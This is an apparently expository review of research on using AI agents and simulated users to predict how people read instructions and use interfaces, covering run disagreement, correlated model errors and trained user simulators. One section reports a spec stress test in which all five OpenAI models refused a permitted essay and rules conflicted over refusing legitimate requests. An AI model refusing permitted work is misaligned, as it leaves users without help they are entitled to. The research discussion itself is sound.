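Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, gave people and 31 models the same sentences and questions. They used four kinds of garden-path sentence and three other difficult kinds, such as sentences with one clause nested inside another:

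| Correct answers | People | GPT-5, little reasoning | 
|---|---|---|
| Garden-path sentences | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Other difficult sentences | 32.4% | 93.7% |

With more reasoning, GPT-5 answered about 89% correctly across all seven kinds. People did so badly partly because they saw one word at a time for 400 milliseconds each, couldn't look back, and had five seconds to answer. Someone reading a leaflet at home can reread a confusing sentence, so the gap between people and GPT-5 is probably smaller there. The procedure is more like glancing at a warning or listening to a recorded message.

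People can also get these questions wrong without misreading the sentence. For sentences like the one about the deer, they answered 13.3% of the questions correctly. Changing the order to "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" removes the garden path, but people still answered only 19.1% correctly. Most apparently assumed that the man was hunting the deer, although neither version says so. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, gives three possible explanations: this kind of assumption, the difficulty of revising a first reading, and the fact that "hunt" suggests an object. If the assumption is the cause, reordering the sentence won't be enough, and a writer needs to say what the man was hunting.

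Amouyal and colleagues also compared each difficult sentence with an easier version. People did better on the easier versions, but only models of intermediate strength did the same, because weak models did badly on both versions and strong ones did well on both. On sentences like "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain", people confused the two characters and scored 36.9%, while GPT-5 got every question right. The strength a model needed to show the human pattern depended on the kind of sentence, so a model that can detect one fault in wording could be too weak or too strong to detect another.

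### Which way the errors run

Testing with an agent overestimates people's success rate when the agent settles on the intended reading and a substantial minority of people don't. Overestimates are probably more common than underestimates, because writers usually intend what most readers would understand, and strong models tend to find that reading. Giving the agent time to reason increases the overestimate if people will read the text only once and in a hurry. If the architect wanted a mirror image and the agent builds one in all 50 runs, the message could still mislead two in five human builders.

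When an agent settles on a reading that few people would choose, its success rate underestimates how often people would understand the wording. In the cat example, two of the instruction-trained models would fail every run, whichever meaning the writer intended, even if most people understood the phrase. A test that stops at the first wrong action can also underestimate how often people would succeed. Human builders often recovered from mistakes by showing their work and asking "like that?", so wording that would be dangerous on a medicine label can be acceptable in a product that lets users preview and undo changes.

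Separate judgments of the wording tend to be too pessimistic, because models flag many sentences that don't confuse people. Knowing more than the readers do can add to this. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) treats ambiguity as depending partly on what a model knows, and the same seems true of people. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous only to someone who knows there is more than one film. An agent that knows all three films may flag the question even if every visitor to a cinema's website has the current one in mind. But when readers know of an alternative that the agent doesn't, such as a second form with the same name in their office, the agent will miss a real ambiguity.

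## Using disagreement between agent runs to find unclear wording

An agent often acts on one reading of an instruction without mentioning any other. But separate runs may act on different readings, so a tester can find unclear wording by comparing runs. The tester does not need a correct answer or a list of possible readings, which means the comparison can reveal an ambiguity the writer never thought of.

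### Grouping the runs

Suppose an office manager has written "Email everyone who hasn't replied by Friday". The tester gives this sentence and the guest list to ten runs of an agent, each with an empty memory, then groups the runs by what they did. Six wait until Friday and email the people who still haven't replied. Three immediately email everyone who hasn't replied yet, treating Friday as the deadline for sending the email. One emails the whole list, including people who have already replied.

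Entropy measures the spread here as it did for clicks, but without scaling to a range from 0 to 1:

entropy = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.3 bits

The entropy of the runs' actions would be 0 if all ten runs did the same thing, 1 bit if they split evenly between two actions, and 3.3 bits if every run did something different. A tester with a hundred instructions to check could start with those that have the highest entropy.

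The number doesn't show what is wrong, so the tester reads one run from each group. Waiting until Friday and emailing immediately both fit the sentence, because "by Friday" can go with "replied" or with "email". Emailing the whole list doesn't fit, so that run was probably a mistake. Leaving it out lowers the entropy to 0.9 bits, but the ambiguity remains. The manager could write "On Friday, email everyone who still hasn't replied", and the tester would run the new wording ten times to check that the agent now waits.

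The tester has to choose groups that suit the question. Comparing the exact text of the emails might put all ten runs in separate groups, while recording only whether any emails went out would put them all in one.

### Whether models split where people do

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) provide some evidence in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that models disagree in the same places as people. They took 14 published political science studies, each with written rules for sorting texts into categories. Thirteen models and the three researchers each applied the rules separately to 100 texts per study.

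For yes-or-no classifications, the researchers measured the models' disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models answering yes. This is 0 when all the models give the same answer and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven studies where people agreed with each other more, the measure averaged 0.075 on texts that all three people classified alike and 0.250 on texts they classified differently. With 13 models, the first average is about what you would get if one model answered differently from the rest on every other text, and the second if two did so on every text. The gap was similar in the other seven studies.

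They also rewrote the rules for one study, adding clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true improvement may be smaller, because these people had helped write the new rules and had already seen the texts. Most of the recent models also agreed more with people under the new rules, but two small models did worse, perhaps because the rules were longer. Nakamura and colleagues advise leaving out any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other, since its disagreement may only reflect its weakness.

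### Stress-testing the rules for AI models

Some AI companies write long documents, called model specifications, about how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement to look for faults in OpenAI's specification.

The study drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three models then wrote user requests that set the two values in each pair against each other, and versions in which the user strongly favours one of them. This produced over 410,000 requests. In one, a user who is about to address the board wants a paragraph, without caveats, promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. An assistant has to choose between following the instruction and giving sound business advice.

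Twelve models answered the requests. For each of the two values, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it), and placed the twelve answers on it. The disagreement score is the larger of the two standard deviations. For example, if five models score 6, 5, 5, 2 and 1 on following the instruction but 3, 3, 4, 4 and 3 on business advice, the standard deviations are 1.9 and 0.5. The disagreement score is then 1.9, above the researchers' threshold of 1.5 for high disagreement.

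Next, three models from different companies judged the answers of five OpenAI models against the specification. In some scenarios, a majority of judges found all five answers non-compliant or ambiguous. This happened in 0.7% of scenarios with low disagreement and 9.7% of those with the highest, about 13 times as often. The rate was 5.1% across all high-disagreement scenarios, compared with 1.1% in a random sample.

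The researchers reasoned that if five models give very different answers and the rules are clear, at least one answer should be acceptable. If none is, the rules may conflict. One conflict arose when users asked for information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses. Under the specification, models should "assume best intentions", which favours answering, but the safety rules favour refusing, so either response broke a rule. The specification also didn't list the particular risks involved.

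Even in the group with the highest disagreement, fewer than 10% of scenarios were of this kind, so the method narrows the search but doesn't replace reading the cases. The five models also answered from their training, without a copy of the rules, so their differences may come from how OpenAI trained them as well as from the wording.

The three judges did have the full text, which makes their disagreement more relevant to its wording. They agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two raters) of 0.42. One answer explained how a bank might assess loan applications. OpenAI's o3 judged that the answer needed a disclaimer under the rule on regulated advice, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it as educational. The specification could settle this by defining when an explanation counts as advice.

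A search for disagreement would miss one case in the study. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification tells them to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

### Agreement on the wrong reading

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether faulty instructions make models disagree. They used 378 short programming exercises in three rewritten versions, which were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Each of three models wrote ten programs per description. The researchers ran the programs on the same inputs and put two programs in the same group only if their outputs always matched. They call it semantic collapse when all ten end up in one group:

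| Tasks on which all ten programs behaved alike | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 59.8% | 50.3% | 73.0% |
| Incomplete | 66.1% | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| Contradictory | 64.6% | 57.1% | 57.4% |

Faulty descriptions increased disagreement on average, but in at least half of the tasks the programs did not disagree at all. In 23% to 55% of the tasks, depending on the model and the fault, all ten programs behaved alike and were wrong. With the original descriptions, this happened in roughly 10% to 16% of the tasks.

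One original exercise asks for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude repeatedly returned the largest number of any kind, but the author's tests required the largest whole number. Claude's reading is at least as natural, and many human programmers would probably choose it too. Richter and Papadakis had no human comparison, so their figures measure how often runs agreed on a reading the author didn't intend, not how often people would have read the text differently from the runs.

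More runs help, but only slowly. If ten runs all agree, they rule out, with 95% confidence, only other readings that the model would choose more than about 26% of the time. Lowering that threshold to 1% takes about 300 runs that all agree. Both figures come from (1 − L)^n, the same formula as for participants who miss a usability problem. With 25 runs instead of ten, all the programs still behaved alike in 24% to 62% of the rewritten exercises.

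Rewording a text until the runs agree can also leave them agreeing on a wrong answer. In another experiment, GPT-4.1-mini asked a simulated user a question whenever its programs differed, added the answer to the description and tried again until the programs matched. On the ambiguous exercises, its success rate rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% for the original descriptions. In the remaining 48.7%, the programs agreed with one another but were still wrong, partly because the questions covered only differences that had appeared between them. A tester who rewords an instruction should therefore check that the runs match what the writer meant.

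### Why runs are not independent

Ten runs of one model share the same training and differ only through the random choice of words. If training gave the model a strong preference for one reading, most runs will repeat that reading. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined sets of 50 runs on hard multiple-choice science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. These questions tested knowledge rather than wording, but the results show that a model can repeat the same mistake in most of its runs.

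Different models share fewer errors than runs of the same model, but still many. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as causes, but didn't test them separately. Models can also make the same error because they share a default. If most of the code they learned from sorts lists in ascending order, they will probably all respond to "sort the list" with ascending order, even if the writer wanted a different order.

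Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much independent information a panel of models provides:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the errors of k models have an average correlation of r, the models are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The corresponding figure for people on the same items was 5.8. Even when all nine models agreed, their answer differed from the most common human answer about 9% of the time.

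Mixing model families is an obvious remedy, but the gain may be small. If two models misread an instruction with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then

P(both misread it) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each misread the same wording 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would misread it 9% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, both would misread it 16.6% of the time, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce that only to 14.5%. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that same drop in correlation when they paired models from different families instead of the same one. They used simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from the models' internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of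 classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Several models are still better than one, since only a comparison between instruction-trained models revealed the ambiguity in the Chinese phrase about a cat.

### Comparing runs, models and people

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, measured all three kinds of agreement on one scale. Models ranked the sentences in web documents by importance, and the researchers compared their choices with passages that people had highlighted for their own purposes. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each model or reader chose 14. The table gives the number of shared choices beyond what the position and length of the sentences would predict:

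| Comparison | Extra sentences shared, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Two runs of GPT-5.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 2.8 |
| Median pair of models | 1.3 |
| Two readers | 0.6 |

Some of the gap arose because the researchers used the models' top choices but a random selection of each reader's highlights. Selecting the models' choices in the same way as the readers' roughly halved the gap between the two leading models and people. Readers may also have had different purposes, while every model had the same instruction. Pairs of 2026 models agreed about three times as much as pairs of 2024 models, a trend that is less favourable for testers who rely on disagreement.

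*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) asked about 250 people and 26 models, run 20 times each, to give a number for what was legally "reasonable" in 25 situations. The spread of answers differed significantly between people and models on 20 of the 25 questions, mostly because the models' answers clustered more tightly. When asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home, most models answered 24, while people's answers varied much more. A tester who had only the models' answers could easily mistake "reasonable notice" for a precise term.

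Research on open-ended writing supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), repeated answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported similarities of 71% to 82% between models and found that their metaphors about time fell into two main groups. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found more than two groups on all 12 topics it re-examined, and criticised the 2025 study for lacking a matched human comparison.

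Human readers aren't fully independent either, so agreement among a few people with similar training can also mislead a tester. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers worked separately from one specification, and their programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this partly to shared interpretations of ambiguous passages. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with agents. On a million test inputs, two or more of the 48 programs failed together 429 times, while independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

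### When disagreement has another cause

Disagreement is a better signal than agreement, but it has causes other than unclear wording. Yang and colleagues found that ambiguous requirements make programs vary more, both between models and between runs of one model, but this doesn't show that most variation comes from ambiguity. *Doc2CI* (2026) tested 16 models on writing configuration files, which tell a service how to build and test software automatically. Researchers examined 86 descriptions on which some models scored far better than others, and attributed only one of these gaps to a description that allowed several correct files.

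In 51 of the 86 cases, some models wrote a short fragment and others a complete file. Another 18 involved broken output, such as an essay instead of a file. The scores measured similarity to a reference file, so the sample may have missed descriptions on which models did different things but scored alike. Unclear descriptions partly caused the 51 cases because they didn't specify whether to write a fragment or a whole file. One added sentence could fix that.

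Models may also understand a text in the same way but have different priorities. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude models tended to emphasise ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's emphasised efficiency. If two models disagree about whether to help with a request, rewording the request may not resolve the disagreement. The answer format can also cause disagreement. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between two values but also let them answer "depends" or "equal". The models gave one of these neutral answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons. Forced choices would have hidden this and might have looked like firm disagreement.

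Two extra sets of runs help to separate these causes. One uses a text that people have already found clear, to measure how much runs differ even when the wording is clear. The other uses a paraphrase of the text being tested. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) describes models that confidently reversed their answers after such a paraphrase, which points to an unstable model rather than an ambiguous text.

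Disagreement between runs can be stronger evidence that an instruction is unclear than agreement is that it is clear. Suppose 20 of a manual's 100 instructions are unclear, and the runs split on 40% of the unclear ones and 10% of the clear ones. The 40% is within the range that Richter and Papadakis found for faulty descriptions, and the 10% is an assumption. The tester then has 16 instructions to inspect, eight of them unclear, so a split raises the chance that an instruction is unclear from 20% to 50%. Agreement lowers it only to 14%, because 12 of the 84 instructions on which all the runs agree are also unclear.

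## Making simulated users behave more like people

Agents that all interpret instructions the same way, or finish a task without a mistake, are poor stand-ins for a varied group of users. Developers have tried to fix this by writing more detailed personas, limiting what agents remember or know, training models on records of real users, and training agents on people's judgments of interfaces.

### Fuller personas

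Details such as age and education did little to make simulated first clicks more realistic. Profiles of how someone communicates seem to help more, at least in chat. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked on a maths problem or a document with one of nine assistants and then rated the assistant. They had GPT-4o play the user in the same tasks and also used it to rate the assistants. With only basic information about the user, GPT-4o averaged about 90 words per message in maths tutoring, while people averaged 16.

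The researchers then gave GPT-4o a profile of each participant, with traits such as how long their messages were and how often they asked for clarification. Its tutoring messages shrank to about 24 words. To compare its ratings with people's, they averaged both within each of 27 groups, one for each assistant at each difficulty level or for each type of document. The rank correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. However, the longer the profile, the less consistently GPT-4o followed the traits that described how the person interacted.

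These correlations probably overstate what a tester could achieve with a new product. GPT-4o wrote each profile from the same conversation that the participant had rated. If someone kept asking a bad tutor to repeat itself, that habit went into the profile and gave the simulator a clue about the tutor. The assistants in the document task were also fairly easy to rank, because people rated seven of them about the same and only the two Phi-3 models differently. If the Phi-3 models had the six lowest of the 27 human averages, a simulator that put those six last and ordered everything else at random would have a correlation of about 0.52.

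Surveying people beforehand avoids the first problem. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people about their background, shopping habits, personality and daily routine. Each person then did two shopping tasks with Amazon's chat assistant, Rufus. An agent running on UXAgent repeated the tasks as that person's "digital twin".

| Average per session | People | Digital twins |
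|---|---|---|
| Messages to Rufus | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Recommended products clicked | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Related questions clicked | 0.13 | 0.78 |

The twins sent about as many messages as people but explored more of what Rufus offered. Their sequences of actions had an average similarity of only 0.11 to those of the people they represented, where 1 is identical. They chose the same product in only one session in 80 (1.3%). Sun and colleagues emphasise that the twins matched people well on whether to buy, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.9. But every participant bought something, so a rule that always predicted a purchase would have scored 1.

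The study doesn't show whether each twin resembled its own person more than it resembled the other participants. Amazon sells so many monitors that two people with the same needs might rarely pick the same one. A tester can check whether the twins reflect individuals by pairing each twin with a different participant. If the twins match those participants just as well, the personas added nothing about the individual.

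The twins also left out most of the complaints. One participant was frustrated that Rufus got their gender wrong and showed men's clothes first. The twins mostly praised how efficient and organised Rufus was. A team that read only the twins' comments would have had little reason to fix the gender problem.

### Predicting what shoppers do next

A stricter test is to have a model predict each action in a real shopping session from the session so far. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) used 31,865 sessions from 3,526 shoppers and found that models trained on the clicks predicted actions significantly better than models given only a prompt. *OPeRA* (2025), which introduces a similar dataset, points to a likely reason: developers train web agents to take the fewest, most direct steps, while shoppers take less direct routes.

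Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, trained a small model called RecVerse on sessions from a large East Asian marketplace. It first learned to copy shoppers' individual actions. The researchers then rewarded it for whole sessions that had a realistic number of clicks and purchases and involved the right kinds of product. The table compares it with Agent4Rec, which relies on a prompt alone:

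| | Real shoppers | Agent4Rec | RecVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 9.1% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Add-to-cart rate | 15.9% | 55.1% | 20.0% |
| Purchase rate | 13.5% | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| Hit rate for the shopper's own items | – | 17.0% | 10.5% |

Agent4Rec had a higher hit rate than RecVerse, mainly because it clicked on so much. RecVerse was closer to real shoppers on every rate, though it still bought far too rarely. People who compared RecVerse sessions with real ones judged the real session more realistic 74% of the time, compared with 98% for an earlier simulator.

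Improving one kind of realism could worsen another. When Tang and colleagues increased the reward for choosing the right kinds of product, the hit rate rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, but the average session's difference from the real length grew from 0.3 steps to 2.8.

RecVerse also provides some evidence on limiting memory, which Zhong and colleagues had suggested but not tried. It keeps the last few steps in detail, brief notes on earlier events, and a summary of what the shopper seems to want. With only the recent steps, it matched shoppers' choices less well. Giving a model more and more old screenshots improved its accuracy at first, then lowered it slightly. A shopper may forget a page but remember wanting a cheap red dress, so a simulated shopper has to forget selectively. The study didn't test whether RecVerse drops the same details that people forget.

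### Why novices are hard to imitate

Limiting an agent's knowledge is harder than limiting its memory, because a tester can delete a stored screenshot but can't easily delete what the model learned in training. The problem is clearest in research on simulated students, since teachers have described many of the mistakes beginners make.

In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied simulated pupils that teachers use for practice. One of them, Raphael, always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, so he gets 351 for 325 − 74. When a teacher asked how many apples would be left after taking 30 from 325, he should have answered 315, but the model gave the correct answer, 295.

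To play Raphael, the model has to avoid the correct method every time and consistently apply the wrong one. Knowing less isn't enough. When asked to take 70 from 120, the model once replied "I don't know", but Raphael would have confidently answered 150. Similarly, someone new to an app doesn't click at random, but may look for podcasts under "Review" because the word seems to fit.

Most of the errors that Xu and colleagues examined came from simulated pupils knowing too much rather than too little. The researchers then retested GPT-5.3-chat on questions where it had made this kind of error. In the subtraction task, it made the error again 61.7% of the time when given only the question, and about 90% of the time when also given the original conversation. Part of that increase may come from copying earlier errors in the conversation, but the rate was still 70.0% when the model generated the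 pupil's side afresh. The researchers chose cases that had already gone wrong, so these figures don't measure how often simulated pupils make this error in general. The increase does suggest that a persona can look convincing in a single question and then fail during a longer task.

Simulated students also give up their mistakes too easily. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, told models to play a student who had given a wrong answer, such as 82 − 25 = 63. The student then got one of three kinds of feedback. It addressed the actual misunderstanding, addressed a different one, or just said that the answer was wrong. If F is the share of students who switch to the correct answer after each kind, then

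selective flip score = F(right feedback) − ½ [F(wrong feedback) + F(generic feedback)]

A student who needed the right explanation every time would score 1. On one set of arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B switched 94%, 93% and 92% of the time and scored about 0.01. Llama 3.3 70B switched 91%, 89% and 73% of the time and scored 0.10. Asking the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference.

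Do and colleagues didn't tell the models what the misunderstanding was, which made selective switching harder. But Raphael's instructions described his misunderstanding in detail, and the model still didn't always stick to it. Do and colleagues also didn't test real students, some of whom would surely find their mistake after hearing only "try again".

The same weakness could mislead someone testing error messages. An agent that enters a date in the wrong format may correct it just as well after "Invalid entry" as after "Use DD/MM/YYYY". The tester would then see no benefit from the clearer message, even if many people needed it.

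Asking a simulated novice to think aloud doesn't make it behave like a real one. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models' explanations were wordier, more coherent and more focused on the solution than those of real beginners. A designer reading them would not see the false starts that show where a screen is confusing.

### Training on students' own answers

Training also works better than prompting for simulated students. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared methods on real maths tutoring conversations. Prompted students did poorly, and trained ones did much better but still had clear limits. Do and colleagues raised the selective flip score by as much as 0.56 through training, but they used model-written examples of how a student ought to react, so their simulated students reflect the researchers'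 idea of a student, which may differ from how real students behave.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, used records of real people instead. They trained a small model on many learners' answers, then made a separate copy for each of 60 individuals and trained it further on that person's own answers. The scores below show how well each simulator matched the individual's responses, with 1 as a perfect match:

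| | GPT-4o, prompted | GPT-5.4, prompted | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess moves | 0.216 | 0.232 | 0.515 |
| Errors in English essays | 0.472 | 0.514 | 0.562 |
| Maths answers | 0.512 | 0.612 | 0.638 |

StudentSim had a large advantage in chess, where its individual training used 1,000 records per player. In maths it had 153 per student, and its lead over GPT-5.4 was small enough that it could be chance. Few product teams have even 153 records of one customer's behaviour, so simulating each customer is usually not feasible, and a model of users in general is more practical.

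StudentSim also learned to respond to a tutor's guidance, and after reading it switched to the correct chess move 91% of the time. Yang and colleagues count every switch to the correct move as a success, even if the real player would not have made it. That may be fine for training an AI tutor, but a simulated user who nearly always benefits from help would make an app's help pages seem more helpful than they are.

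### Training a model to write the user's messages

Developers normally train chat models to write the assistant's replies, but in *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained one, UserLM-8b, to write the user's messages. They had GPT-4o summarise what the user wanted in each of 343,951 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They left details out of the summaries because a model given every detail would just repeat them. UserLM-8b learned to predict the user's next message from the summary and the conversation so far and, after the assistant's last reply, to produce a marker that ends the conversation.

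| | People | GPT-4o, prompted | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 94.0% | 74.4% | 94.6% |
| Rated human-written by an AI detector | 90.2% | 3.3% | 80.2% |
| Stays in the user's role | – | 38.9% | 94.0% |
| Keeps to its original goal | – | 71.0% | 94.7% |
| Ends at the right point (F1, out of 100) | – | 1.4 | 63.5 |

To test whether a simulated user stayed in role, the researchers had it ask an assistant a multiple-choice question. The assistant said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, usually gave one, as if it were the assistant. In a product test, a simulated customer that does this solves the problem the product was supposed to solve.

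As the assistant on 65 maths and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but they report no human results on these tasks. UserLM-8b often added demands that weren't part of the task, such as a particular name for a function, and it skipped more of the details that the assistant didn't strictly need. Some real users do both, but nobody measured whether they do so as often. The lower score could therefore be too low, as scores were with the trained user models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

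The study also compared larger and smaller models, and found that a better assistant wasn't reliably a better simulated user. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini on three of six measures and lost on the other three, including both tests of whether a model sticks to its role and goal. Llama's larger assistant also won three and lost three against its smaller one. The abstract's claim that better assistants make worse simulators is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. UserLM-8b, by contrast, beat a smaller version of itself on all six measures.

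### Training agents to judge usability

An agent can also learn to recognise a bad interface without behaving like a user. Gao and colleagues trained agents to explore a website for up to 50 steps and then score its usability from 0 to 100.

For training data, a coding agent built 879 working imitations of popular websites, then made 1,707 versions with deliberate faults, such as missing feedback or actions that users couldn't undo. Seventeen people with design experience also compared pairs of sites without deliberate faults. They often disagreed, and their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

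Nobody knew the correct score for any site, so the reward depended on the gap between the two versions. Suppose an agent gives the original an average of 62 and the faulty version 58, and the researchers want a gap of at least 20. The midpoint is 60, so the targets become 70 and 50. Runs with scores closer to these targets earn more reward, and the agent then trains on the best run for each site. The simpler method of using targets of 100 and 0, which assumes that the original deserves 100, improved the agents much less.

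The researchers tested the best agent on imitation websites that it hadn't trained on. It scored 0.632 at telling originals from faulty versions and 0.607 at matching the designers' preferences. Both scores are areas under a precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, and differ from the AUC used earlier for coding tasks. Before training, the agent did worse than chance on the faulty sites. After training, it also beat GPT-5-mini and the much larger Kimi K2.5, though stronger models were available. A designer using it to choose between two drafts would still get many wrong answers.

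The new test sites came from the same coding agent as the training sites, so they were only partly unfamiliar. Three of the researchers checked the faults the simulated user reported, scoring each 1 if valid, 0.5 if partly valid and 0 if invented. Training raised the average score from 0.44 to 0.62 on the imitation sites, but only from 0.37 to 0.39 on real websites, which were a harder test. Some of the false reports came from the simulated user's limitations, such as clicks that missed because it took about five seconds per step.

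The method also depends on designers' preferences, and the researchers didn't measure whether more people completed tasks on the sites designers chose. Even an agent that agreed perfectly with designers could miss the same problems for beginners that designers miss.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

Playing a confused user is a skill that models might get better at, as they have at coding, and some evidence supports this. GPT-5.4 predicted students' maths answers much better than GPT-4o, and Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally leaked less knowledge that the pupils they were playing shouldn't have.

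But progress is uneven. GPT-5.4 was barely better than GPT-4o at predicting chess moves, and both did far worse than Maia2 (0.45), a specialised model trained on human games. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-5.5 leaked slightly more in conversation with high reasoning effort than without reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also found that models rated higher as assistants often weren't more realistic when simulating customers.

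A common objection to the optimistic view is that developers train models to be helpful and accurate, which makes them less prone to human mistakes. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a "competence paradox", since a good simulated student has to reproduce the flaws that developers try to remove. Naous and colleagues tested part of this objection by training user models from a base model and from one already trained as an assistant. They measured perplexity (2 raised to the average surprisal in bits), which is lower when a model predicts real users' messages better. On conversations from a different dataset, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 27.25 when it started as an assistant, and 14.92 or lower when it started as a base model. Training on hundreds of thousands of real conversations apparently didn't remove the habits left by assistant training.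 *User Simulation via Language Models*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, also argues for starting from base models.

This makes assistants a poor starting point, but better simulators may still be possible. UserLM improved with size, and so did RecVerse on most measures, because their developers had trained them to behave like users. More capable assistants may also be better at hiding what they know when told exactly what to hide.

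In a usability test, though, the tester usually can't write those instructions. Raphael's teachers already knew his mistake, but a designer runs a test to find out what people will misunderstand. A model that acts out a misunderstanding from its prompt only shows the designer what they already knew. To find new misunderstandings, the model needs to have learned how people go wrong on similar screens, because nobody has records of people using an interface that is still a draft. So how well that learning transfers to a new interface matters more than how well the model acts. UserLM-8b predicted users' messages better than the other models on a dataset it hadn't trained on, but Gao and colleagues' agent lost most of its improvement when it moved from imitation websites to real ones.

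## Checking agent results against a small group of people

Testers can't know in advance how well an agent's behaviour will carry over to a new interface or text, so they have to check it against people using the same material. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easier and harder ones. They also advise reporting whether the main conclusions still hold with people.

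### Running the comparison

Suppose a shop has listed 450 page-and-task pairs for its website. In one pair, the page is the returns page and the task is to find out what it costs to send back a jacket. An agent attempts all 450 pairs, and people attempt 50 of them.

The 50 pairs should include easy and hard ones, because if people succeed on every pair, the tester can't check whether the agent fails where people do. The tester can sort the pairs by difficulty, using the designers' judgment or an earlier set of agent runs, and draw at random within each level. The tester then needs to weight each level's results by its share of all the pairs on the site. If people succeed on 96% of 25 easy pairs and 60% of 25 hard ones, the simple average is 78%. But if three-quarters of the site's pairs are easy, the estimate for the whole site is 0.75 × 96% + 0.25 × 60% = 87%.

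People and agents need the same task wording, starting page and success criterion. If each person does several tasks, the order should vary from person to person. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared people with image-recognition models, recommends shuffling because people make more mistakes when they are tired. With a fixed order, more of those mistakes would fall on the last tasks, making them look harder than they are.

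How to divide the people among the tasks depends on the aim. For estimating a success rate, each pair should ideally go to a different person. If five people do ten pairs each, one confused participant can affect ten results. Even a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same person would make the 50 attempts only about as informative as 26 independent ones. For finding trouble spots, several people should attempt each task, because a single participant may succeed where many others would fail.

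### Matching the comparison to the claim

| Claim | What to compare |
|---|---|
| A certain share of people will succeed | The agent's success rate and people's |
| More people will succeed with one design than another | Which design comes out ahead with the agent and with people |
| People will have trouble in certain places | Which tasks the agent and people fail, using kappa |

For the first claim, a test with 50 people has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points if about three-quarters of them succeed. That is enough to detect an agent that overestimates the success rate by 20 points, but not one that is off by five.

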